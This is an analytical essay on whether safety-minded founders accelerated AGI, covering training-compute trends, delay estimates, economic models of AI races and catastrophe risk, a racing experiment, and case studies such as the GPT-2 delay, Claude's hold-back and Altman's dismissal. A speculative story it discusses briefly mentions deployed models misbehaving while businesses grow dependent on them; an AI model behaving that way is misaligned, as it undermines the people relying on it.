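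He had two main reasons. People who learned about the dangers of AGI seemed to race towards it instead of hesitating, and people who worried about AGI had done a very large share of the work towards it. He thought the second fact could have another explanation, since the community attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and who might have done well at AI research anyway.

Habryka was almost certainly sincere. He was writing privately, the conclusion counted against years of his own work, and he acted on it by closing the office. But he wrote soon after FTX collapsed, which had badly damaged his trust in the whole community, and he offered no calculation.

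In a later exchange, a reader asked whether "quite large" meant something like 6 to 48 months or more than a decade. He could see how the founders had brought AGI research forward by making it respectable to spend millions of dollars on general-purpose models, which would otherwise have looked like science fiction. But he expected this to change when the research started much more than when AGI arrived. Demand from gamers would still have funded fast graphics chips, and as those got cheaper, somebody would have tried scaling up and convinced investors. He thought that even if the founders had given the field a ten-year head start, a world without them would reach AGI less than 48 months after ours.

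Others in the exchange gave widely different estimates. One, who was angry about what had happened, put the speed-up at about five years. Another gave a 3% chance that it exceeded a decade. A participant who had worked on reviving LessWrong had thought people had 10 to 40 years in mind, and was surprised that anyone's figure was as low as five. The reply was that someone would have tried the same things within a decade unless hardware stopped improving.

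Some of the disagreement disappears once one notices that the guesses are about different events.

| Who guessed | What they imagined away | What would come later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the 2023 exchange | The safety community's influence | AGI | Under 4 years, or about 5 |
| The 2025 essay on "moderate accelerationists" | OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |
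| A critic of Anthropic | Anthropic | Advanced AI | 3–5 months |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks |

The essay's estimate of a few years and Christiano's estimate of a few weeks could both be right. Without OpenAI, a good chatbot might not have appeared until 2025, but faster progress afterward might have recovered most of the delay.

People who think the effect was small also point out that researchers such as Sutskever, LeCun and Hassabis would have worked on AI whether or not anyone had written about its dangers. Others usually reply that most of the field didn't take AGI seriously, so safety-minded people did a modest share of all capability research but a much larger share of the work by people aiming for AGI. They think starting a lab should count as part of that work. This seems right about the years before 2020, but it matters less now that every large AI company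 says it is pursuing AGI or something close to it.

### Training compute before and after 2015

If the founders sped AI up a great deal, the growth of training compute should show some sign of it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) collected estimates for more than 100 milestone systems. Training compute doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 (growth of about 1.6 times a year) and every 6 months from 2010 to 2022 (4 times a year).

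The founders can't have caused that acceleration. DeepMind only started in 2010, and its 2013 game-playing system used less than 1% of the compute of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that a University of Toronto team trained in 2012.

Late 2015 is a better candidate. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* finds that companies then began to release a separate group of large-scale models, which started 100 to 1,000 times above the existing trend and doubled every 10 months. Its example is AlphaGo, from DeepMind. A lab with safety-minded founders therefore seems to have started a new era, but the paper's conclusion expresses doubt about whether the large models really form a separate group. Two versions of AlphaGo also distorted the trend so much that Epoch AI left them out of its 2024 analysis. Epoch AI's table of models lists both at less than 10^21 operations, well below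 the 6.6 × 10^21 for a translation system that Google built in 2016. If the table is right, Google's ordinary product work used at least as much compute as DeepMind's research by then.

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI also found that the compute of frontier models, defined as the ten largest at any time, grew by a factor of 6.9 a year from 2010 to mid-2020, but only by about 4.2 a year after 2018. Growth therefore slowed in the years when OpenAI was pushing hardest for scale.

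That counts against the idea that the founders sped up growth in training compute, but they may have kept it from slowing further. Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early experiments were tiny compared with the hardware already available, so growth was easy until about 10^22 operations. After that, a lab needed a large cluster dedicated to one model. Somebody had to approve the cost, so a leader with strong convictions could make more difference than before.

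### Was GPT-3 ahead of the trend?

GPT-3's jump in training compute was smaller than its tenfold jump in parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 3.1 × 10^23 operations. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had used 1.1 × 10^23 seven months before GPT-3's announcement, and Meena, the chatbot that Google wouldn't release, used the same amount in January 2020. Seven months of growth from AlphaStar's level, at the frontier's long-run rate of 5.3 times a year, gives about 2.9 × 10^23. GPT-3's compute was therefore almost exactly on trend for AI as a whole.

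GPT-3 was more of a leap among language models. Apart from Meena, the largest earlier language model in the table is Google's T5, which used about a ninth of GPT-3's compute. Microsoft's largest used about a nineteenth. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of language models grew unusually fast until around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Growth then slowed to about 5 times a year.

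DeepMind and OpenAI built some of the models that make up the trend, so GPT-3 being on trend doesn't prove that it would have come anyway. A better test is to exclude their record-setting models and see when a developer without safety-minded founders first used as much compute. The dates below come from the same Epoch AI table.

| Record-setting model | Date | First comparable model from elsewhere | Gap |
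|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (DeepMind) | October 2015 | Google's translation system, September 2016 | 12 months |
| AlphaGo Lee (DeepMind) | January 2016 | Google's translation system, September 2016 | 8 months |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | October 2019 | Google's Meena, January 2020 | 3 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, August 2021 | 14 months |

These gaps are short, but without GPT-3 the delay would probably have been longer than the gap suggests, because other developers learned from it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, had the GPT-3 paper to work from, and so did everyone else who trained a model of that size in 2021.

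Google's record over the same period also casts doubt on the idea that it would soon have built GPT-3 unprompted. Google announced Meena in January 2020, and no Google model in the table used more compute than Meena before September 2021. If Google had followed the trend of 5 times a year, the compute used in its largest training run would have grown more than tenfold in that time. The database is incomplete, and Google may have been training big models that it announced later, but it evidently wasn't scaling up at the trend rate as a matter of course.

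Hao quotes a Chinese researcher who said that nobody in China would have given a team $1 billion without a clear account of what the technology would be good for, and that companies there began to fund gigantic models with enthusiasm only after ChatGPT. That may be true of the enthusiasm, but the table shows that the server maker Inspur passed GPT-3's training compute in October 2021, and that Baidu used three times as much as GPT-3 that December, almost a year before ChatGPT. Because both companies came after GPT-3, they are evidence that OpenAI's example spread quickly, not that China would have built such large models without it.

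### If the leading budget had been ten times smaller

A rough calculation shows how much depends on what other companies would have done. Suppose that without the safety-minded founders, the largest training run at some date had used a tenth of the compute. If compute then grows by a factor of g each year, the world reaches the original level after t years, where

g^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log g

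Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the delay would be 1.4 years.

At the other extreme, nobody raises spending, and training runs grow only because a dollar buys more computing power. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, which is a reasonable estimate, it doubles every 2.3 years and the delay is 7.7 years.

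The difference is so large because cheaper computing power has not been the main source of growth. Epoch AI split the recent growth in training compute into three yearly increases: chips became 1.41 times as fast, and training runs used 1.69 times as many chips and lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for only a little over a quarter of the total. The rest came from people choosing to pay for more chips and longer runs. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1).

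A middle estimate comes from the record of companies without safety-minded founders. The size of their largest training run grew about seventeenfold between Google's translation system of September 2016 and Meena in January 2020, or 2.3 times a year. At that rate, today's systems would have come 2.8 years later. Starting from a Google language model of December 2014 instead raises the growth rate to 3.1 times a year and shortens the delay to two years.

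These figures measure how long it takes to use the same compute, but a lab can also reach the same capability with less compute if its methods improve. The last column includes a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in methods, the lower figure that Cunningham and colleagues report for small models.

| Other companies' training compute | Growth per year | Delay to the same compute | Delay to the same capability |
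|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the trend since 2020 | 5 times | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| Grows as it did from 2016 to early 2020 | 2.3 times | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |
| Grows only as computing gets cheaper | 1.35 times | 7.7 years | 3.3 years |

The tenfold starting gap in compute is an assumption. It is close to GPT-3's lead over T5, but GPT-3 used only about three times as much compute as Meena. With a threefold gap, the 1.4-year figure falls to about eight months and the 7.7-year figure to 3.7 years.

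The price of computing is uncertain too. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 of 2016. That is a 1.5-fold improvement each year for nine years, which would cut the longest delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. But AI companies paid for some of that improvement by buying chips, so chips would probably have improved more slowly with less AI spending.

The disagreement over the number of years is therefore mostly about whether other companies would have raised their spending without an example to follow. The best evidence that they would have is Google's record. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train Google DeepMind's top models grew about fivefold a year from 2012 to 2024, a period that begins before OpenAI existed, and that even the large Gemini Ultra run of 2023 fits the pattern. But the second half of that period includes Google's response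 to GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and some of the models came from DeepMind, which also had safety-minded founders. The fivefold annual trend since 2020 has the same problem, because OpenAI had already shown that scaling worked.

The hardware-only case is also hard to believe, because it assumes that no company with a few million dollars to spare would try a larger language model for nearly eight years, although Google and Nvidia were already training bigger ones each year. Google's hesitation makes a delay of more than 1.4 years likely, but 7.7 years is still implausible. A delay of two or three years for a model like GPT-3 fits the evidence best, though the true figure could be much lower or higher.

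### A world that finds scaling late

Even if the first large language models had come two or three years later, the systems after them might not have been delayed as much. A piece of speculative fiction that has circulated among people who work on AI safety describes how the lost time might be made up. In its world, nobody warned about AI or founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the research. Transformers catch on because they are easy to run in parallel, and cloud providers offer the first big language models as one more service, at about the level of a slightly improved GPT-2.

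Companies use these models for help desks, purchasing and paperwork, and the public begins to notice in 2025. Nobody has a reason to train much larger models until hobbyists discover that size helps. The big companies then quietly adopt the idea, and by early 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on models and running them on 2027 chips instead of 2024 ones. Progress is then much faster than it was in our world. When models misbehave, companies respond with dashboards and audit logs. By the time anyone asks what happens if the systems become more generally capable, businesses already depend on them for most of their decisions.

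Its author says it is a story, not evidence. It is useful because it is specific enough to check, and one assumption looks shaky. In the story, a training project on the scale of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more, only about three years after the real GPT-4. If computing gets 1.35 times cheaper each year, it gets about 2.5 times cheaper in three years, and a drop from $100 million to $5 million would take ten. The author partly accounts for this by having ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, license its technology to other firms during the pandemic. Without that stroke of luck, a world that spent less on AI would probably have fewer chips and a less sudden ending.

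The basic idea of catching up doesn't depend on those details. Suppose serious scaling starts five years late on the original budget. If compute per dollar increases by a factor of 1.35 a year, that budget now buys about 4.5 times as much compute. If companies then increase the compute in their training runs tenfold a year instead of fivefold, they need about 3.5 years to reach the level that originally took six, which cuts the delay from five years to two and a half. The tenfold rate is invented, and shortages of chips, electricity or experienced staff could easily prevent it. But some catching up is likely, so today's systems would probably be delayed less than GPT-3.

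### Two mistakes in the accounting

The founders could have sped up the technology even if somebody else would certainly have built it. If the next company would have taken two years longer, the founders brought the model forward by two years. "Someone would have done it" is nearly always true of a technology that many people want, but it doesn't establish when. People very often conclude from it that the founders made no difference, without asking how much later the technology would have come.

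If every safety-minded founder, funder and early researcher had been missing, the delays would have added up, because each replacement would have taken some time to find and might have been less convinced that AGI is possible. The mistake of overlooking this is harder to spot when people make the argument one person at a time. Tallinn may be right that other investors would have funded Anthropic without him, and an engineer who declines a job at a lab usually has a replacement, but neither example shows how long it would have taken to replace the whole group.

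The other mistake is to count the labs among the safety community's effects but leave out its other effects. Some people argue that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of efforts to build up the community, those efforts have probably done more harm than good so far. Defenders answer that the count must then also include the researchers who now work on catastrophic risk and several leading companies that at least consider the problem. The participant who had worked on LessWrong's revival would not have traded the forum's entire history, including its work setting out the alignment problem, for five more years.

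Others question whether the five years would have been worth much. They argue that most alignment research done before language models was bound to be a dead end, because researchers were imagining systems very unlike the ones that arrived, and that useful preparation only began once there were language models to study. On this view, researchers lost useful time only if the founders shortened the gap between language models and AGI. Bringing both forward by three years would leave that gap unchanged.

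This argument is a good reason not to value every lost year equally, but it is overstated. Christiano's work on human feedback began with simulated robots and video games and carried over to language models. Governments and the public could also have used the extra years, whatever researchers did with them.

If others would eventually have scaled up language models without the safety community, others would eventually have worried about them too, so the good credited to the community needs the same scrutiny as the harm. The story of the quiet world assumes that prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become concerned, which is a strong assumption once the systems are powerful and in use everywhere. The community probably brought forward both the technology and the worry about it, but nobody has a good estimate of which it brought forward by more.

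## Would commercial prizes alone produce a race?

Nobody can tell from history how fast the labs would have gone if the people running them hadn't worried about AI, but economists can model a simplified version of that case. They assume that labs want only money, that the first to finish wins a prize, and that going faster is more dangerous, then work out what the labs would do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The teams differ in skill, and each decides how many safety precautions to skip to go faster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

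In the *Racing to the precipice* model, extra teams and enmity between teams can both make a disaster more likely. Both effects are stronger when taking risks matters more than skill. This makes sense because a very skilled team can win with its precautions in place, but when recklessness decides the race, any team can win by being more reckless. Information about the other teams also raises the danger, probably because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows it could take the lead by dropping a few more precautions.

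The model doesn't depend on fear of AI. EA Forum's *AI race* notes that it applies to any technology where the first team to succeed gets most of the benefit and teams can go faster by relaxing their precautions. Enmity is the only part of the model that isn't commercial, and it is close to concern about who controls AI, since it makes a team care who wins.

### What makes a profit-seeking lab hurry

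Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the commercial incentive with a model of three labs. The labs go through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. If all three use half, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as a scenario, not an estimate.

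These labs fear a catastrophe only because one at any lab wipes out the value of all three. Slowing down reduces the danger because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. Gan measures the danger as hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophes happen. Hazard adds up over time, and a total of 1.39 gives the 75% chance of catastrophe.

A lab's hurdle is the cut in the industry's total hazard that would make it accept one more month of delay. A high hurdle means a lab in a hurry. It has three parts:

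- Discounting: money is worth more now than later. At 3% a year, a month's delay costs a lab 0.25% of its value.
- The hazard externality: a lab that speeds up endangers its rivals' value as well as its own, but ignores their losses. With three labs, this adds 0.50%.
- The contest: arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. This adds 7.5%.

With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a number κ (kappa) for how much the prize depends on arriving early,

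hurdle = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π = 0.25% + 0.50% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

In the contest, every lab has a basic value B, and the winner gets 3B more. Three evenly matched labs each have a one-in-three chance of winning, so each is worth 2B on average. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance by about 1.7 percentage points, which adds 0.05B, or 2.5% of its value. Discounting brings the gain to 2.75%. Because one lab's research produces only a third of the industry's hazard, the hurdle, which Gan measures for the whole industry, is three times this gain, or 8.25%.

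The next table shows what happens when Gan removes these forces. (The 37 months comes from putting Gan's research share into the formula for arrival dates.)

| What the labs take into account | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and their own losses | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest and every lab's losses | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
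| Their own losses, with no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule that binds all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the drop to the level under the common rule. If the labs already count each other's losses, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of that drop. The average of the two shares is 65%, or 44% if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%. The contest therefore explains most of the race only if the danger is high. The contest and the labs' disregard for each other's losses also amplify each other, and neither alone produces anything close to the full race.

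### Does a selfish lab hesitate?

The third row of the table fits poorly with the funding thesis. These labs care only about their own value, yet they spend a third of 1% of their compute on research, because a catastrophe would destroy the company. A selfish monopolist would go as slowly as labs under the common rule. So a lab that cares only about itself can still have a strong reason to hesitate over compute if it believes in the danger. The claim that an unworried lab wouldn't hesitate is more plausible for a lab that thinks catastrophe is impossible.

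The percentages shouldn't be taken literally. Gan leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the takeoff, and in practice that money is a large reason to keep improving models.

A bigger problem is that Gan had no data on what a head start is worth. Instead, Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half of their compute on research and chose the value of κ, the strength of the contest, that makes them do so. The calculation therefore shows that a year's head start would have to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 to produce such a race. If the contest is half as decisive, the labs spend 8% of their compute on research and the risk is 49%. If it is twice as decisive, they spend 95%, the most the model allows.

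The market so far suggests a weaker contest, since OpenAI's early lead with ChatGPT didn't stop business customers from moving to better models. But a lead in the last stage before superintelligence might be much harder to overturn. A lab's behaviour depends on how large its leaders *think* the advantage is.

### Slowing down alone, or together

If one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule and the others remain free to respond, they cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is a large fall, though only 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Most of it happens because the slower lab no longer adds its share of the danger. Even if the others hadn't reacted, the risk would have fallen to about 61%.

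This is evidence against the excuse that restraint is pointless because someone else will do it anyway. However, the model assumes that all labs are equally dangerous, so it makes no difference to the world which of them wins. A safety-minded founder would reject that assumption.

Even a small private advantage from cheating makes a voluntary promise to go slowly hard to keep. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race. A binding agreement could run into competition law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from cooperating even when cooperation is clearly beneficial.

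Gan finds one other way to reach the slow pace, which is for every lab to publish all its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so there is no race. This is only a weak defence of the researchers who published the scaling laws, because the result depends on every lab publishing everything without delay. If a lab publishes late or keeps some of its research private, it can still compete for a head start, and foreign rivals can read the published findings too.

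Better safety research makes racing labs go faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk at the old speed falls from 75% to 63%. But because speed is now less dangerous, the labs raise the share of compute they spend on capabilities research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. People concerned about safety can therefore speed up a race between profit-seekers without founding a lab or training a model, though their work still reduces the overall risk.

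### More labs

With two labs, Gan's takeoff period lasts almost 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three it lasts 18 months, and with four or five it lasts under 15 months and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. Each new lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. On these numbers, a founder who starts a third lab out of concern about safety, roughly as Anthropic's founders did, would make both existing labs go faster.

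It matters here that Gan assumes each new lab brings its own compute and that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every new lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the labs may respond by spending less on research, but total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, with up to five labs.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the same question with a model in which firms share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in doom but delays it. In the model, when more firms share the pool, the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed, and the risk of doom if AGI arrives goes up. More competitors can therefore increase speed even when they bring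 no new money.

The model also has a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is smaller than this, but when it is larger, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still be rational because a firm that drops out doesn't stop the others, so it may face the same danger with no chance of the prize. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, which supports the funding thesis on speed. The extra resources can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

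### When rivals can watch each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps to it. In reality, a lab can speed up when it sees a rival doing so, and that possibility can also help it slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge.

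A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability grows, and shrink at rate β as its rival's grows. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting restraint is possible.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may both race or both keep pace with safety. Either pattern is stable once it is established.
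- If it is above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to keep pace with safety, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the payoff to a firm with a small lead if it waits for its rival to catch up and then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The leader gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down, and this 1.5% loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

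In Fudenberg and Koh's model, commercial incentives alone can produce either a race or restraint. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the losses to the rest of society. Concern about safety therefore slows the labs, as it does in Gan's model when each lab counts the others' losses. Faster progress in safety also makes restraint easier, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. But firms that wait advance their AI only as fast as safety improves, so better safety research still brings more capable AI sooner.

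Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide what they have built. Suppose a rival sees a model only when its owner deploys it, six months after building it. At g = ½, a firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can react. In a middle range of danger, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is high enough, firms can keep to the safe pace however long the delay, and if it is low, they can't at all. Outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay.

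This seems to contradict the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models differ in what a team can do with the information. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams choose only once, so knowing about a rival only helps a team decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond later, so each knows that cheating will start a race. Their model seems closer to the situation of the frontier labs, which watch each other constantly and change their plans within weeks.

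### An AI race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, nearly all of whom played to the end. They received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

Pairs of players acted as rival technology companies. In each round, both chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid about 3 pence more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won £2, but a winner who had played Unsafe could have a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum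 of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who played Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of their appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held up. (They added the 10% version later.)

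When they then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their opponents. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about level, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of the player choosing Unsafe next by 80–90%. In the analysis planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs taking more risks overall than others, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

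The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it rose to 0.113 when the researchers left out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly more risk. I would treat "falling behind drives unsafe development" as a hypothesis for another experiment.

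The experiment's small stakes are a less serious limitation than its design. Every player had a competitor, so the experiment can't show what competition added. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the main worry about AI is that one lab endangers everybody. But the players still tended to respond to reckless competitors by being reckless themselves, even though they had no fear of AI and no fortune to win. That is modest evidence that a race can keep going without unusual motives.

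### When worry makes no difference

The labs' goals are an assumption in all these models, so the models aren't evidence of what any real founder wanted. They can be used to work out when a safety-minded lab and a profit-seeking one would do the same thing.

Gan's winner is worth 4B and each loser is worth B, so losing costs a company three quarters of what it would have had by winning. Now imagine three equally matched labs whose leaders care only about how the future turns out. Each thinks that if a rival wins, and the world survives the takeoff, the future will lose a fraction d of the value it would have had if their own lab had won. The contest part of their hurdle follows the same formula as before, with the prize share replaced by

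π = d / (d + N(1 − d))

Gan doesn't make this comparison, but the algebra is the same whether the prize is money or the future.

| What the leaders think a rival's victory would cost | d | Contest part of the hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly higher risk of disaster | 0.04 | 0.2% a month |
| Half of the future's value | 0.5 | 3.8% a month |
| Three quarters of it | 0.75 | 7.5% a month |
| Nearly all of it | 0.95 | 13% a month |

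Leaving aside discounting, a safety-minded lab and a profit-seeking lab go at the same speed if they have the same resources, face the same rivals, agree about the danger, and think losing the race would take away the same fraction of what they care about. In the earlier one-lab formula, this is the point at which a little more compute leaves expected harm unchanged.

A founder who thinks only that his lab is somewhat more careful than its rivals falls near the top of the table, and should go far more slowly than a company that wants the money. To race as hard as the company, he has to believe that a rival's victory would ruin most of the future even if nothing went wrong on the way. He could easily believe this if he expected the rival to become a dictator, but it would be hard to believe if he thought only that the rival was less careful. Going by these numbers, control concern seems much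 more effective than safety concern at making a lab race, and seems able to make a lab race harder than greed does.

The two kinds of lab also look alike when both have reached a limit. In Gan's four-lab case, every company already spends as much as it can on research, so a somewhat more worried one might spend the same amount. A shortage of chips or money would also hide the difference.

The models also assume that everyone knows there is a prize and roughly how to win it. That describes 2026 reasonably well, but not 2019, when Google's leaders still expected little from scaling up language models.

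## Have labs given up money or speed for safety when the two conflicted?

A lab that fears catastrophe and a lab that wants only money may train models at the same speed, so we can learn more about their motives from decisions where caution meant losing sales or time. A company that didn't care about catastrophe would accept that loss only to avoid a bigger one, such as a lawsuit. So for each decision, we need to ask how much the lab gave up, how long the decision lasted, and whether a selfish company would have done the same.

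It also matters whether the lab held back a finished model or stopped training new ones. A lab that withholds a model can keep scaling at full speed, and its lead may even grow.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. It said people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

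OpenAI gave up very little by delaying GPT-2's release for nine months. It had no product to sell, and newspapers paid far more attention to GPT-2 because its makers thought it might be too dangerous to publish, which was useful publicity for a lab looking for investors. The delay didn't slow OpenAI's research either, since in Hao's account holding back releases was part of Dario Amodei's plan for scaling quickly. The decision is still fair evidence that people at OpenAI took misuse seriously, since most labs then published everything.

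OpenAI never published GPT-3's parameters and instead charged customers to use the model over the internet. In June 2020 it said that this let it cut off anyone who misused the model, and that the revenue would pay for its research. Both reasons were probably true. But because keeping a model private could now make money, a lab's refusal to publish its best models was no longer much evidence of concern about safety.

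Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 looks more like a sacrifice. It trained the first version that spring and, as it later wrote, used it for safety research "rather than public deployments". By the time it made Claude generally available in March 2023, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and won the largest audience any chatbot had ever had. Anthropic could have released first, and the delay may have cost it billions of dollars.

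That figure depends on hindsight, though, and a sacrifice should be measured by what people expected to lose. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. Anthropic was a small research company that had just raised $580 million, so it had no urgent need for customers. OpenAI also waited about seven months after training GPT-4 to release it, and said it spent much of that time making the model safer. It could wait because it already had ChatGPT on the market.

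Still, Anthropic's explanation is hard to reconcile with a commercial motive. It said it began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company trying to make money would want to release a model while it was far ahead. The delay is probably the clearest case of a frontier lab giving up a commercial lead to avoid speeding up a race. It came before Anthropic had meaningful revenue, and it ended when other companies had already released the kind of model Anthropic was holding back.

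### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Five days later the company announced he would return, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over safety, though people often describe the dismissal as a fight between safety and money. A law firm reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and, according to the company's summary in March 2024, found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The summary came from a board that had kept Altman in charge, and OpenAI didn't publish the full review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.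 Both accounts can be true if the directors concluded that they couldn't oversee a chief executive they didn't trust, whatever he was planning to build.

The crisis is better evidence of what happens when a board's decision threatens a great deal of money. Staff held shares in future profits and expected to sell some in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Investors had good reason to abandon the deal if Altman stayed away. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and promised to match their pay. It also had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's models, so the staff could plausibly have continued their work there. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. In it, they complained that the directors had said allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

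Money wasn't the staff's only reason for threatening to leave. The board had explained its decision very badly, many employees liked Altman, and even Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, signed the letter. But the shares and Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. The directors had the formal power to let the company collapse or merge it with a more careful rival, and Sutskever later testified that they discussed a merger with Anthropic, but they gave way within a week. A board that wanted to slow OpenAI down for safety reasons would have faced the same pressure from employees, the share sale and Microsoft's offer.

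OpenAI also made a safety promise that would have slowed it down. In July 2023 it pledged that, over the next four years, a team working on how to control superintelligent AI would get 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but his complaint matches what the other sources said.

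### Anthropic's two decisions of February 2026

Anthropic made its own expensive promise in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It never announced a pause under that commitment. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

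The obvious commercial explanation is that the promise to pause had become too expensive to keep. The company's business was small in 2023, but by 2026 a pause could have lost it billions of dollars in sales. However, someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe could also accept Jared Kaplan's argument against one company stopping alone.

But the new condition greatly weakens the promise. If every lab in a close race had this policy, none would pause, because none would have a significant lead. The policy could make Anthropic pause only when it was far ahead, which is also when it would lose the least by pausing.

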